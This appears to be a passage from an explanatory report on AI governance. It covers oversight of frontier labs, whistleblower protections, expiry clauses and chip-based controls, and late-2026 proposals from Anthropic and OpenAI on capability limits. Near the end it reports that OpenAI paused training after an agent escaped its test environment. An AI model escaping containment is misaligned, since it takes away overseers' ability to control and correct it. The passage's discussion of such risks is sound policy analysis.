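Outsiders need to know about a power grab before they can object to it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Unusual changes in such figures could reveal that a project was secretly rushing ahead or reserving its best systems for a few insiders.

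Companies can still decide what evidence the public sees. The evaluation organisation METR gained unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. The agreement allowed METR to disclose the removal. In a government project, officials could classify both the evidence and the fact that it had been removed.

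Staff who see wrongdoing may then be the only source of information. Existing American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A danger from AI may be hard to prove in advance, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also recommends copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. A representative could speak for employees who want to stay anonymous.

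Congress could repeal these protections, and managers could evade them by giving dissenters less access to information. Automation would weaken them even if nobody interfered. A project with 5,000 researchers would have 5,000 potential whistleblowers, but if AI replaced nearly all of them, only a few dozen might remain, all chosen by the leader.

### Expiry dates

MacAskill wants any joint project to begin under a temporary agreement that its members must renegotiate after some years. His precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that 11 countries founded under interim rules in 1964. The United States began with about 61% of the votes but accepted a limit of 40% in the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. The United States had good reason to compromise, because a global telephone network is worth little if other countries won't connect to it.

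An AGI project might no longer need anyone's cooperation by the time its rules expired. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends research on controls built into AI chips, and in principle engineers could design chips that stop working unless several countries renew their permission. The project would then lose its computing power if those countries did not agree to renew it. Its leaders could still make their own chips or disable the controls, so the renewal deadline would have to come before they could do either.

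### Where things stood in December 2026

Governments had not created a central AGI project or banned superintelligence by early December 2026, and most of the public argument was about slowing down several competing companies. In September, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside every leading company, common limits within democracies and cooperation with authoritarian states where possible. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of its message as "police yourselves".

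Two weeks earlier, Trump had rejected calls for stricter rules, Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. A strong, smart president is a poor substitute for any of the safeguards above, since several of them exist to restrain the president.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

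On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", so they were not asking for a single project.

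They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance scores 4, and one that gives it a one-in-two chance scores 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

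Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but had doubts about using this one as a limit. The measure applies to a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. A company could therefore use that stage to make its models much more capable while staying under the limit.

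A better measure would not solve the larger problem. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, and had lost ground to competitors as a result. It wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, much as the ten fishing villages would all gain from a limit on boats. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An inspector with the power to stop any training run could fill that gap without building AI itself. Its power would still need limits, because it could favour one company by approving only that company's models.

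American rules would not bind China. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, but also wants the United States to maintain its export controls. In his September essay he warned that it would be hard to verify whether authoritarian governments were keeping to any wider agreement. A hotline can keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't let either country check what the other is training.
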